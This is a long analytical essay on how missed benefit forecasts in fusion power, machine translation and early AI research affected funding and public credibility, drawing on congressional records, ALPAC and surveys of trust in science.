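# What broken benefit forecasts did to the credibility of earlier science programs

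## Benefit forecasts, warnings and institutional credibility

Governments and companies pay for large scientific programs years before the programs produce anything customers or patients can use. Program leaders therefore ask for money based on the benefits they expect, such as electricity from fusion, an end to cancer deaths, or cheap and frequent flights to orbit. They often set a date for delivering these benefits and often miss it.

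Some of these institutions also have to warn people about danger. An agency that promotes a reactor may also have to report a leak, and health officials who said a vaccine would stop an outbreak may have to announce that the virus is spreading again. Scholars of science policy have long worried that failed promises make people less likely to believe later warnings. The worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies that forecast enormous medical and economic gains from AI also warn that it could do catastrophic harm. Whether the worry is sound depends partly on what happened to funding and trust after earlier promises failed, and partly on how much a missed promise should count against a warning.

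### Terms

A *benefit forecast* is a public statement that a program will deliver a named good, usually by a set date or at a set cost. President Kennedy made one in May 1961, when he asked Congress to pay for a crewed Moon landing, and NASA met it in 1969. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2014) point out in *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* that Kennedy knew the technology did not yet exist. In their account, such a forecast gives researchers a common target, gives officials a reason to release money and attracts investors and collaborators, all of which makes the goal more likely to be achieved.

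A *broken forecast* is a benefit forecast whose date, cost or result the program did not meet. When President George H. W. Bush proclaimed the 1990s the Decade of the Brain, the targets included stopping or curing Alzheimer's disease, and neither had happened by the decade's end. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen nevertheless think the attention and investment left neuroscientists much better placed than their colleagues of 1990, so a program can break its forecast and still be worth the money.

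An *overclaim* is a forecast made with more confidence than the evidence supports at the time. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported a Stanford stem-cell experiment under a headline saying that it had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial gave all eighteen patients the treatment and could test only whether the procedure was safe. The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, uses the case to argue that a speaker can exaggerate benefits without saying anything strictly false or meaning to mislead. Overclaims and broken forecasts often coincide, but not always. If an engineer gives a project a well-supported 70% chance of success and it fails, the forecast is broken but was not an overclaim. A director who says a project is certain to succeed when its odds are about even has overclaimed, even if it does succeed.

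A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* describes a 1976 government plan under which a demonstration plant could put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000 if a sequence of test facilities were built on schedule. The facilities fell behind schedule, so strictly the forecast was never tested, but people who remember the date and forget the condition will count it as broken.

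A *warning* is a public statement that a danger exists or is growing, as when a geological survey tells a town that a large earthquake has become more likely. A *safety assurance* is a public statement that a danger is low or under control. In the stem-cell story, both the newspaper and the scientific paper also gave such an assurance when they stressed the procedure's safety, although six of the eighteen patients suffered serious adverse events.

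*Credibility* is how far an audience changes its beliefs in response to what an institution says. If a resident thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood this week and a weather service bulletin raises that estimate to 60%, the service has a good deal of credibility with this resident. If the bulletin raises it only to 12%, the service has almost none. Pollsters rarely measure this and instead ask people how much they trust an institution. Trust is related but different, since someone can report little trust in an agency and still leave the house when its staff say the river is rising.

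### Competence and honesty

People may discount what an institution says because they doubt that its staff know the answer (competence) or that they say what they know (honesty). Psychologists usually divide trust more finely. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, describes the common scheme of ability, benevolence and integrity, to which some researchers add openness. Benevolence can be treated as part of honesty here, because officials who do not care about their listeners have one more motive to slant what they tell them.

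People rate scientists' competence more highly than their honesty. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people. They found that 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest. Another 31% chose the midpoint of the honesty scale, and 11% thought most scientists were dishonest. The large undecided group is presumably the easiest to sway, which would make scientists' reputation for honesty more vulnerable than their reputation for competence.

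A missed date can damage trust in scientists' competence or in their honesty, because the public can't tell from the miss alone what caused it. If a laboratory promises a working reactor by 2000 and has none by then, one taxpayer might conclude that the physicists misjudged the difficulty. Another might conclude that they knew it would take longer and said 2000 because a date of 2040 would not have brought in the money.

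Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel tested a similar situation in a laboratory in *Is Trust for Sale?* (2015). They had 137 psychology students watch what seemed to be another participant solving puzzles, first for that player's own profit and then for a partner's. The player always did badly for the partner, left them €3 short and blamed a lack of skill. In the competence version, the player had done just as badly when playing for their own profit, so the excuse was true. In the honesty version, the player had solved every puzzle when playing for their own profit, so the excuse was a lie. The experimenters then varied how much the player paid back and asked the students whom they would rather work with on an unrelated task. Repayment restored trust when the player had lacked skill, but not when the player had lied, even if they repaid three times the loss.

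Haesevoets and colleagues explain this with an idea from earlier work, that people expect competent individuals to have bad days but believe that only dishonest individuals lie. A single lie is therefore stronger evidence about character than a single poor performance is about skill. Findings from students playing for a few euros may not carry over to government agencies over several decades. The students could also see how the player had done when playing alone, while a taxpayer seldom learns what a laboratory's managers privately believed about their target date. Internal memos and leaked estimates matter so much in these histories because they show what the managers believed.

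The distinction between competence and honesty matters for warnings because competence is largely specific to a task. Missing a construction deadline is little evidence about whether an agency's staff can read a radiation meter, but lying about the deadline gives people a reason to doubt what the staff say the meter shows.

Audiences do not always judge scientists' honesty and competence separately. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of it rated US scientists as more biased, which makes sense, but also as less well informed, though an endorsement carries no information about how much scientists know. Candour does not reliably protect an institution either. Ivani and Dutilh Novaes (2022), in *Public engagement and argumentation in science*,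 cite research in which lay people took scientific uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, and other studies that found no harm to trust. Scientists who hide their doubts risk their reputation for honesty, but disclosing them may make scientists seem less competent.

### Funders, the public and people at risk

Funders (legislators, agency officials, investors) have to decide where to spend limited money. They follow a program for years, can question its managers, and may understand from the start that a target date is more a hope than a commitment. They can also respond to delays in ways nobody else can, and they don't always cut funding. When US fusion officials moved their demonstration reactor back by about a decade in 1976, the responsible congressional committee called the delay unacceptable and added money, according to Rowberg's (2000) history for the Congressional Research Service,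 *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

Most people never hear about a particular milestone, so they may not notice when it is missed. They rely more on a general sense of who is speaking and for whom. In a survey of 4,262 UK adults summarised in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), trust in scientists depended less on judgements of expertise than on whether people felt that scientists were on their side. Overall, 63% gave scientists at least seven out of ten, while 42% expressed high trust in scientists in government and 34% in those in private companies. For some people, a promise can do harm even while it is still on schedule. In *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection for enriched public debates*, Dorthe (2025) argues from fieldwork among opponents of mRNA vaccines and climate engineering that the grand promises that help scientists win grants can look like threats to people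 who feel they have no say in the future being promised.

The third audience is the residents, patients, doctors and local officials who must act on a warning. They may die if they disbelieve it, but believing it can mean evacuating or closing a business. Their opinion of scientists in general may be a poor predictor of what they will do. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data behind the survey by Cologna and colleagues, therefore separately measures people's willingness to rely on scientific guidance in their own choices, and treats it as a behavioural form of trust.

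Audiences may also care who within an institution is talking. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults that found significantly more confidence in the career scientists at three federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. If audiences can tell the two groups apart, they might still mostly trust a staff epidemiologist's warning after a director breaks a promise.

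### The problem of attributing cause

If a program misses its forecast date and then loses funding or trust, the sequence does not prove that the miss caused the loss. Budgets and trust also change with wars, energy prices, elections and scandals.

Fusion research illustrates the difficulty well because Congress left a written record. Rowberg finds that the program's budget grew fast during the energy shocks of the 1970s and declined in the later 1980s, when oil had become cheaper. A cut in 1995 left the program with 40% less than it had requested, which he attributes largely to a general wish to rein in federal spending. He also thinks the growing distance to a working plant helped turn Congress away from energy targets and towards basic science, so the missed dates did have some effect. Low funding can also cause missed forecasts. Congress set a target of 2000 for a demonstration reactor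 but did not appropriate the money it had authorized to meet it, which helped make the forecast fail.

Changes in public trust are even harder to attribute to broken forecasts. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a presidential election, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41% (AP-NORC, 2026). An agency's forecasting record is the same for both parties, so it could not plausibly explain these opposite shifts. Low confidence in institutions generally also makes it harder to isolate any particular cause. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in national institutions is below 30% for the fifth year running.

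Long-run survey trends fit poorly with the idea that each failed promise does lasting damage to public trust in science. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites data in which the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024. The share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) also describes half a century of overall stability, although Republicans, who once trusted scientists more than Democrats did, now trust them considerably less. Many famous broken forecasts date from those fifty years, so the stability is decent evidence against a large general effect. It is weak evidence against smaller effects, because a question about "the scientific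 community" cannot measure lost faith in fusion engineers or in a single agency.

Some writers nevertheless treat the matter as settled. *Below the Surface* (2026) says flatly that repeated unfulfilled promises corrode trust, citing Master and Resnik's *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013). But Master and Resnik attributed that view to "many scholars" and wrote that little was known about how hype affects trust.

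Better evidence comes from people who give their reasons, such as a committee that cites a missed date when it cuts a budget, or residents who cite an old promise when they explain why they stayed. But a committee may also cite a missed date to justify a cut it already wanted. Timing helps too, because a missed deadline cannot explain budget cuts that came before it unless the funders expected the miss.

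### The programs

The table gives one prominent forecast from each program. These forecasts are well known mostly because they failed, so the table cannot show how often benefit forecasts fail. A fairer sample would include successes such as the Moon landing.

| Program | Who forecast what | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | US Congress, in a 1980 act: a demonstration reactor | 2000 | Congress did not fund the plan in full, as Rowberg records, and nobody built the reactor |
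| Machine translation | Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, 1954: usable automatic translation in important fields | Three to five years | In 1966 a government committee judged machines slower, less accurate and dearer than human translators; US funding collapsed |
| Early AI | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer as world chess champion | Ten years | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
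| Cancer research | Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, 2003: an end to suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Cancer killed about 600,000 Americans in 2015 |
| Genome research | Francis Collins, leader of the US genome project, 2000: a complete transformation of medical treatment | 15 to 20 years | Gene-based treatments reached some cancers and rare inherited diseases; care for most common illnesses changed much less |
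| Nuclear power | Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1954: electricity "too cheap to meter" | Within a generation | Nuclear electricity never became that cheap, and many later US plants ran far over budget |
| Space Shuttle | NASA, early 1970s: dozens of flights a year at about $10 million each | The 1980s | NASA never flew more than nine in a year, at a far higher cost per flight |
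| Earthquake prediction | A US National Research Council panel, 1976: routine, reliable predictions in well-instrumented areas might be possible with enough commitment | About ten years | Routine prediction never arrived; an earthquake that government seismologists expected at Parkfield, California, before 1993 came in 2004 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Rochelle Walensky, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, March 2021: vaccinated people do not carry the virus | Immediately | Infections among vaccinated people became common, and in July 2021 the agency again advised many of them to wear masks indoors |
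| AI companies | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives | Not yet due |

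## Fusion power: how Congress answered decades of missed dates

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, which makes it a plasma, a gas of free electrons and bare nuclei that no solid container can hold. The main US civilian program began in secret in 1951 and tries to hold the plasma with magnetic fields. The government declassified the work in 1957, and congressional committees then published reports assessing it almost every year. Rowberg based his history on those reports.

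Most of the forecasts concerned breakeven, scientific feasibility or a demonstration reactor. At breakeven, the fusion reactions release as much energy as was used to heat the plasma. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, so breakeven means Q = 1. Scientific feasibility means exceeding that ratio, and a working power plant needs a Q above 10. A demonstration reactor is a prototype power plant, which engineers can build only after the physics works.

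### A later date brought more money

*Fusion* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, reports that people in the fusion program in the 1950s thought the physics would be fairly simple, and that some predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. Plasma leaked out of every device they tried, and the mood was gloomy for much of the following decade. In 1967 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for both houses, still accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's target of showing feasibility in 10 to 11 years.

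In 1969, Soviet physicists announced that a doughnut-shaped magnetic device called a tokamak held plasma far longer than rival designs. American laboratories switched to tokamaks, and the Commission's forecasts became more specific. At hearings in 1971, its officials said they could show feasibility by 1980 if they had enough money. In 1973, they said they were slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. Congress responded by giving the program $56.8 million for fiscal 1974, more than the $47.5 million the administration had requested.

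In 1974 the Commission moved the date for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. The Joint Committee told it to speed up and raised the program's authorization, the amount Congress permits an agency to receive. Two years later officials reported that the reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this delay "unacceptable", restored the late-1990s goal, and raised the authorization again. The appropriations committees, which decide the actual funding, agreed, and the program received $312.4 million for fiscal 1977, about ten times its budget of six years earlier.

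Missed dates did not visibly hurt the fusion program's funding in the 1970s. Committee members seem to have believed that more money could help the program meet a target date, so when one slipped, their remedy was to increase funding. They were also legislating during an energy crisis. GAO attributed the growth in funding partly to a general belief that fusion would help with the nation's energy problems and partly to a series of announcements about possible breakthroughs.

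### The 1976 plan and its price list

The officials who reported the 1976 slip worked for the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over fusion from the Atomic Energy Commission. Their *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, published that July, replaced the single target date with five funding paths called Logics. The plan's costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from fiscal 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts up.

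| Path | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at a steady, arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
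| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Faster programs cost slightly less in total, except at the fastest pace, because they required fewer years of laboratory operations. They cost far more per year, though, and Congress appropriates money annually.

The planners carefully made their dates conditional on physics and engineering results as well as money, and they scheduled a formal assessment of the tokamak for 1979. Under Logic III funding, good results would bring the reactor forward to 1995 and disappointing ones would push it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the program would have to stop and reassess, and there would be no target date. The planners also wrote that other people would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much it would spend.

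The administration chose a slower pace and a smaller budget than Logic III required, but the 1998 date remained because Congress preferred it.

### A goal of 2000 without the budget

In September 1979 GAO told Congress that earlier predictions of breakeven had been "overly optimistic", that parts of fusion were still basic research and that its commercial potential was unknown. It also asked the Department of Energy, which had by then absorbed ERDA, not to overstate fusion's prospects in budget documents and press announcements. The department agreed that fusion was a long-term option, but wanted any statement saying so to be balanced by a mention of the high potential payoff.

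The caution had little effect. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* quoted John Clarke, the department's deputy associate director for fusion, promising "a package we can deliver in 10 years". He meant a clearly defined design for a prototype plant, which engineers might turn into hardware by the end of the century. The House had just voted 365 to 7 to speed up the program. President Carter signed the bill in October. In his *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980), he spoke of "a limitless energy source" and mentioned no date or condition.

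The U.S. Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The plant did not have to be economically competitive. In the act's findings, Congress stated that funds, "rather than technical barriers", currently limited progress. That was an overclaim, since the auditors had written thirteen months earlier about unsolved and perhaps undiscovered problems.

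In another finding, Congress stated that the faster program would need its budget doubled within seven years, before inflation, with 25% increases in fiscal 1982 and 1983. Congress adopted the date but did not commit itself to this funding, because findings are not binding and the Act's funding section covered only fiscal 1981. Even for that year, the Act authorized only what the ordinary budget law provided.

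Funding quickly fell behind the Act's schedule. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) that the program had $466.1 million by fiscal 1983, 24% less than scheduled. The department, citing its budget, no longer planned to build either the engineering device or the demonstration plant. It intended to build one intermediate test reactor and let industry judge whether fusion was commercially viable. An electric-industry research manager and others told GAO that companies would make no large commitment until somebody had built a prototype showing that fusion could be profitable. For fiscal 1988 the Act's schedule implied $788 million, but the program got $335 million.

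### Does the funding excuse hold?

Defenders of the program say that its forecast was conditional and that the government failed to meet the condition. Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning group and later ran a non-profit fusion foundation, writes in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* that experts had judged fusion ready for engineering development for more than 20 years and that a "weak-willed government" would not manage or fund it properly.

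The budget record largely supports him. The next table compares the funding that two of the 1976 paths required with what Congress appropriated, in millions of 1978 dollars. The appropriations come from the table in Rowberg, converted with the inflation adjustment he uses there.

| Fiscal year | Needed for 1998 (Logic III) | Needed for about 2005 (Logic II) | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
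| 1981 | 648 | 386 | 298 |
| 1985 | 686 | 415 | 273 |
| 1988 | 879 | 572 | 190 |

Funding was below the Logic III level in the first year and below Logic II as well from fiscal 1980. So when Congress set a target date of 2000 in law, the program was funded at a level that would produce a reactor some time after 2005, if ever. Rowberg, who had no stake in the program, thinks a demonstration plant could possibly have been running on the projected schedule if the program had received the money.

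Lack of money is a much weaker excuse for the missed breakeven dates. The Commission had made its 1980 feasibility date depend on adequate funding, and funding rose steeply. By GAO's count, magnetic and laser fusion together received nearly one and a half times as much in fiscal 1974 to 1979 as in the previous 23 years. The expected date for breakeven still slipped from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. Congress also paid for the machine that was supposed to achieve it, the $314 million Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. In 1983 the department expected breakeven there in 1986. When Rowberg wrote in 2000, after the reactor had closed, the best result from any large tokamak running on deuterium and tritium was a Q of about 0.6, short of the 1 that marks breakeven.

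Laser fusion, which the government funded mainly for weapons research, also missed its forecast dates. Officials predicted breakeven in fiscal 1978. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean expected the multibillion-dollar National Ignition Facility in California to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. Physicists got the machine, but ignition came in December 2022, about twelve years later than forecast.

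The forecast date was also only as reliable as the chance of getting the budget it depended on, and in 1980 nobody promoting the date seems to have said what that chance was. Presidential advisers handled this better in 1995. They called a demonstration reactor by about 2025 a reasonable goal if the funds were available, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Details of PCAST Report on U.S. Fusion Energy Program* (1995). They also warned of a "strong probability" that the funds would not be available, so readers of their review could discount the date themselves.

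The funding shortfall therefore explains why there was no demonstration reactor in 2000, and may be the whole explanation. But the physics research fell behind schedule even when it was funded, so there is little reason to think Logic III would have met its schedule.

### Forty or fifty years

In 1983 Congress noted that a proof of feasibility seemed close but that practical power was a very long way off. The next year officials told the House Appropriations Committee that practical power was 40 to 50 years away. The committee expressed concern and proposed $64 million less than the administration had requested for fiscal 1985. The final appropriation was $43 million below the request. This later date accompanied a cut, whereas later dates had brought extra money in 1974 and 1976.

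This is the closest the record comes to showing that a receding date cost the program money. A slip from the 1990s to the 2000s could still make a committee want to hurry, but a reactor two generations away was less likely to, because hardly anyone voting on the budget could expect to see it.

In 1989 House appropriators complained that the date for commercial fusion kept moving further away. Rowberg finds no explicit target date from Congress after the late 1980s, but the Department of Energy still adopted a target of 2025 on the advice of a 1990 panel. Its plan assumed the fusion budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal 1996.

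Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in fiscal 1996. It appropriated $244.1 million, which was 34.5% less than the $372.6 million of fiscal 1995 and 33.3% less than the $366.1 million the department requested. Rowberg puts the cut at 40%, measured in one place from the previous year's budget and in another from the request, but his own table supports neither. The 40% figure may come from the Senate's version of the bill, which would have given the program $225.1 million, just under 40% less than the year before. Spending did end up 40% below its 1995 level in fiscal 1997, but only after allowing for inflation.

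Even a one-third cut was more than the program's supporters thought it could withstand. Presidential advisers had called $320 million a year the minimum that could responsibly maintain some momentum towards practical fusion.

Congress also told the department to turn the program towards the underlying science. The department dropped its 2025 date and renamed the program Fusion Energy Sciences. In 1998 Congress moved it from the energy supply account to the science account and ended US participation in ITER, a planned international test reactor. A White House budget official said in 1999 that his office would now judge fusion on scientific excellence, as it judged high-energy physics. Congress seemed happy with the smaller program, and for fiscal 2000 it appropriated more than the department had requested. By then the department had no target date for commercial fusion power.

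### What else could explain the cuts

Cheap energy is the rival explanation that Rowberg returns to most often. It fits the budget's rise in the 1970s and fall in the 1980s well, and also the lack of growth in the early 1960s, when fuel was cheap and secure. It fits the late 1970s less well, because the program's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in fiscal 1977 and was about 11% lower by fiscal 1981, despite the second oil shock in between. High energy prices seem to have been necessary for growth but not sufficient.

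Deficits best explain the 1996 cut, as Rowberg argues. The committees never said so outright, but the presidential advisers had expected deficit reduction to change fusion's finances drastically. Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* gives another reason, that Congress had grown impatient with the delay in building ITER. That would make the cut a kind of punishment for lateness, although much of the delay came from several governments failing to agree on construction. When Congress made the cut, the department's official target was 2025, still thirty years off, so the program had not yet missed it.

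The cost of the machines is harder to separate from the missed dates. Each step needed a bigger device, and the planned successors to the Princeton reactor were cancelled one after another. The department cancelled one ignition experiment in the early 1990s with the consent of Congress, and the 1996 cut ended another planned tokamak. Rowberg believes that the cost of another 40 to 50 years of work at the level of the late 1980s was a major reason why Congress changed the program's direction. On that account, the long estimate hurt the program by implying a high total cost, which legislators could have rejected even if they believed everything the officials told them.

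If fusion officials had lost credibility, Congress would have stopped believing them or doubted their honesty. There are hints of this in the 1989 complaint and in the way committee reports stopped giving dates. Rowberg also advised that support for long projects would probably depend on "clear and conservative goals and timetables", which suggests the old ones had been neither. But his account gives no instance of a committee accusing the physicists of deceiving it, and Congress kept praising their science.

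Fusion's distance from practical use could even protect the program. The Reagan administration's first budget, for fiscal 1982, cut the request for renewable energy research from $654.4 million the year before to $241.7 million, but raised the request for fusion from $396 million to $460 million. The administration wanted private companies to pay for technologies near the market and the government to pay for basic research, and fusion was far enough from working to count as basic research. Oil prices and deficits seem to have influenced the fusion budget most, while the missed dates mainly made the program easier to cut.

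### Fusion dates in late 2026

The year 2025 passed without a demonstration plant, and the best-known dates now belong to private companies. Helion Energy, in Washington state, has said it will supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company, valued at $15.5 billion, was hedging on that timeline in September. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC that is meant to pass breakeven. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive described SPARC in August as about 80% complete, though experts disagree about how soon fusion power will become commercial. Commonwealth has also applied to connect a power plant to the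 grid in the 2030s.

Commentators still bring up fusion's missed dates. In *Less Than 10 Years?*, Tyler August (2026) responded to the grid application with the familiar exchange in which one person says fusion is ten years away and someone older points out that it always has been. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) was openly sceptical in its headline. Worrall (2026), writing on a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, asked sarcastically in *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable* who could have predicted the delay.

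Investors have kept funding fusion. This summer Commonwealth Fusion raised another $1 billion, the industry's largest single round since the same company's $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Including $863 million raised last year, the three rounds total more than $3.6 billion in five years. This doesn't show that investors believe the dates, because a venture fund can sensibly buy a share in a company that will probably be late, or fail, if success would be valuable enough. Legislators in the 1970s may have reasoned similarly.

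The old record should still count against the new dates, especially where they depend on the physics. The programs missed breakeven dates in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, and the laser that eventually succeeded was more than a decade late. Researchers raised the fusion power their machines produced about 100-million-fold in the two decades before 1995, but progress never kept to the schedule. The record is weak evidence about how fast a well-funded company can build a plant, because Congress never funded such an effort, and about whether today's executives are honest, because different people made the earlier forecasts.

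SPARC will be a fairer test of Dean's argument than anything Congress paid for after 1980. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog, acknowledges that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy. If SPARC becomes the second soon after its completion, the case that money was the main obstacle will look much stronger. If it runs for years below breakeven, as the Princeton reactor did, it will be hard to blame a lack of funds again.

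## Machine translation and early AI: when missed promises ended funding

Congress raised the fusion budget after missed dates in the 1970s, but two other fields lost much of their funding. American agencies largely stopped paying for machine translation after 1966, and the British government withdrew much of its support for artificial intelligence after 1973. AI funding slumped again at the end of the 1980s. Writers on the field's history call these slumps "AI winters" and usually blame hype. In *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), an essay from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Janis Stöckle concludes that unkept promises, above all, seem to have triggered them.

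### A demonstration with chosen sentences

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated Russian sentences into English, producing lines such as "TNT is produced from coal." The program held about 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had picked sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, forecast usable translation in important fields within three to five years. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they spent nearly $20 million on machine translation and related research over about ten years.

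In 1963 the main sponsors (the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of the RAND Corporation, had worked on machine translation.

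The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as useful text produced by machine without human editing. Nobody had yet produced such a translation of general scientific writing, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. The Georgetown team had tried in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed people to correct the output. The corrected version took slightly longer to produce and cost more than human translation. In a separate test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

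The committee also printed recent output from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology, next to the sentences from 1954. The 1954 sentences were easier to read because the team had chosen simple ones to translate, while the newer systems had to translate whatever the article contained. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Dostert's forecast was an overclaim because a good result on chosen sentences was very little evidence of how well a program would translate others.

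Even a working system would have had few customers. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's machine system, with human editors, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. All federal translation cost about $13 million a year. The committee said its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need. Fusion's supporters in Congress believed there was a pressing need for fusion, which is probably a large part of why the two programs fared so differently.

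### What ALPAC recommended, and what the agencies cut

ALPAC recommended continued government spending on two kinds of work. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted agencies to fund as a science whether or not it would help practical translation. The second was improving translation, done mostly by people, through reliable ways to measure quality, faster methods for human translators, shorter delays in editing and printing, better glossaries, and comparisons of machine aids. The committee declined to name a budget for the second.

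Pierce proposed a budget for linguistics after Academy officials began to fear that readers would take the report as a reason to end funding for that field too. He suggested four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 each, or $2.5 to $3 million a year in total. This was more than the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on machine translation.

The officials' fear was reasonable, because most of the language-processing research that agencies funded at the time was on full-scale machine translation (Hutchins, 1996, in a re-reading of the report), so a loss of faith in translation threatened most of the field. Funding for translation did largely end, though one popular AI textbook exaggerates in saying that the government cancelled all of it. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA still had projects, and Pangeanic,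 a translation company, adds Wayne State University.

The agencies had also begun to lose interest before ALPAC published anything, and its report seems to have settled an argument they were already having. The CIA's last listed grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in fiscal 1959, $0.6 million in 1962, $2.0 million in 1964 and $0.7 million in 1965.

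Machine-translation researchers called the ALPAC report narrow and biased because the committee had judged their work almost entirely by the needs of American officials reading Russian. ALPAC's own data give them a little support. The committee had 23 translators both translate text and correct machine output, and concluded that correcting took as long as translating. That was true on average, but the four fastest translators slowed down when they corrected machine output, while several slower ones sped up and two roughly doubled their pace. A less hostile committee might have recommended machine output for the slower translators.

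ALPAC partly doubted the field's competence, but it accused nobody of dishonesty and credited machine-translation research with much of a revolution in linguistics.

### How extreme were the early AI forecasts?

Some AI researchers promised far more than Dostert had. Muehlhauser (2016) studied their forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that wanted to know whether past AI hype should make people discount current predictions. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, traced many of the best-known forecasts to their original texts, and asked what he would have believed at the time. The boldest forecasts he found came from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky of MIT and the British mathematician I. J. Good.

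| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | Probably a machine far cleverer than any person | 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI substantially solved | Within a generation |

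Muehlhauser concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the period. Simon's 1960 sentence sounds less extreme in context, because he added that people would keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Elsewhere that year he was blunter, predicting machines that could fill any human role in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The most extreme quotation may be false. In it, Minsky tells *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence is three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

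Extreme forecasts were also fairly rare. Most early AI papers contained no forecast about human-level machines. Of the 65 published forecasts Muehlhauser worked with, only five came from the first generation of AI scientists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. So even at the height of the hype, nearly three quarters of respondents expected it to take longer than forecasts like Simon's implied.

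Some eminent scientists had doubted rapid progress years earlier. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that most AI work was experimental and had little practical use. At a panel in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, tried to make Pierce more optimistic, but he answered that he was "not at all converted". Pierce had never trusted AI researchers' forecasts, so he can hardly have lost faith in them by the time he chaired ALPAC three years later.

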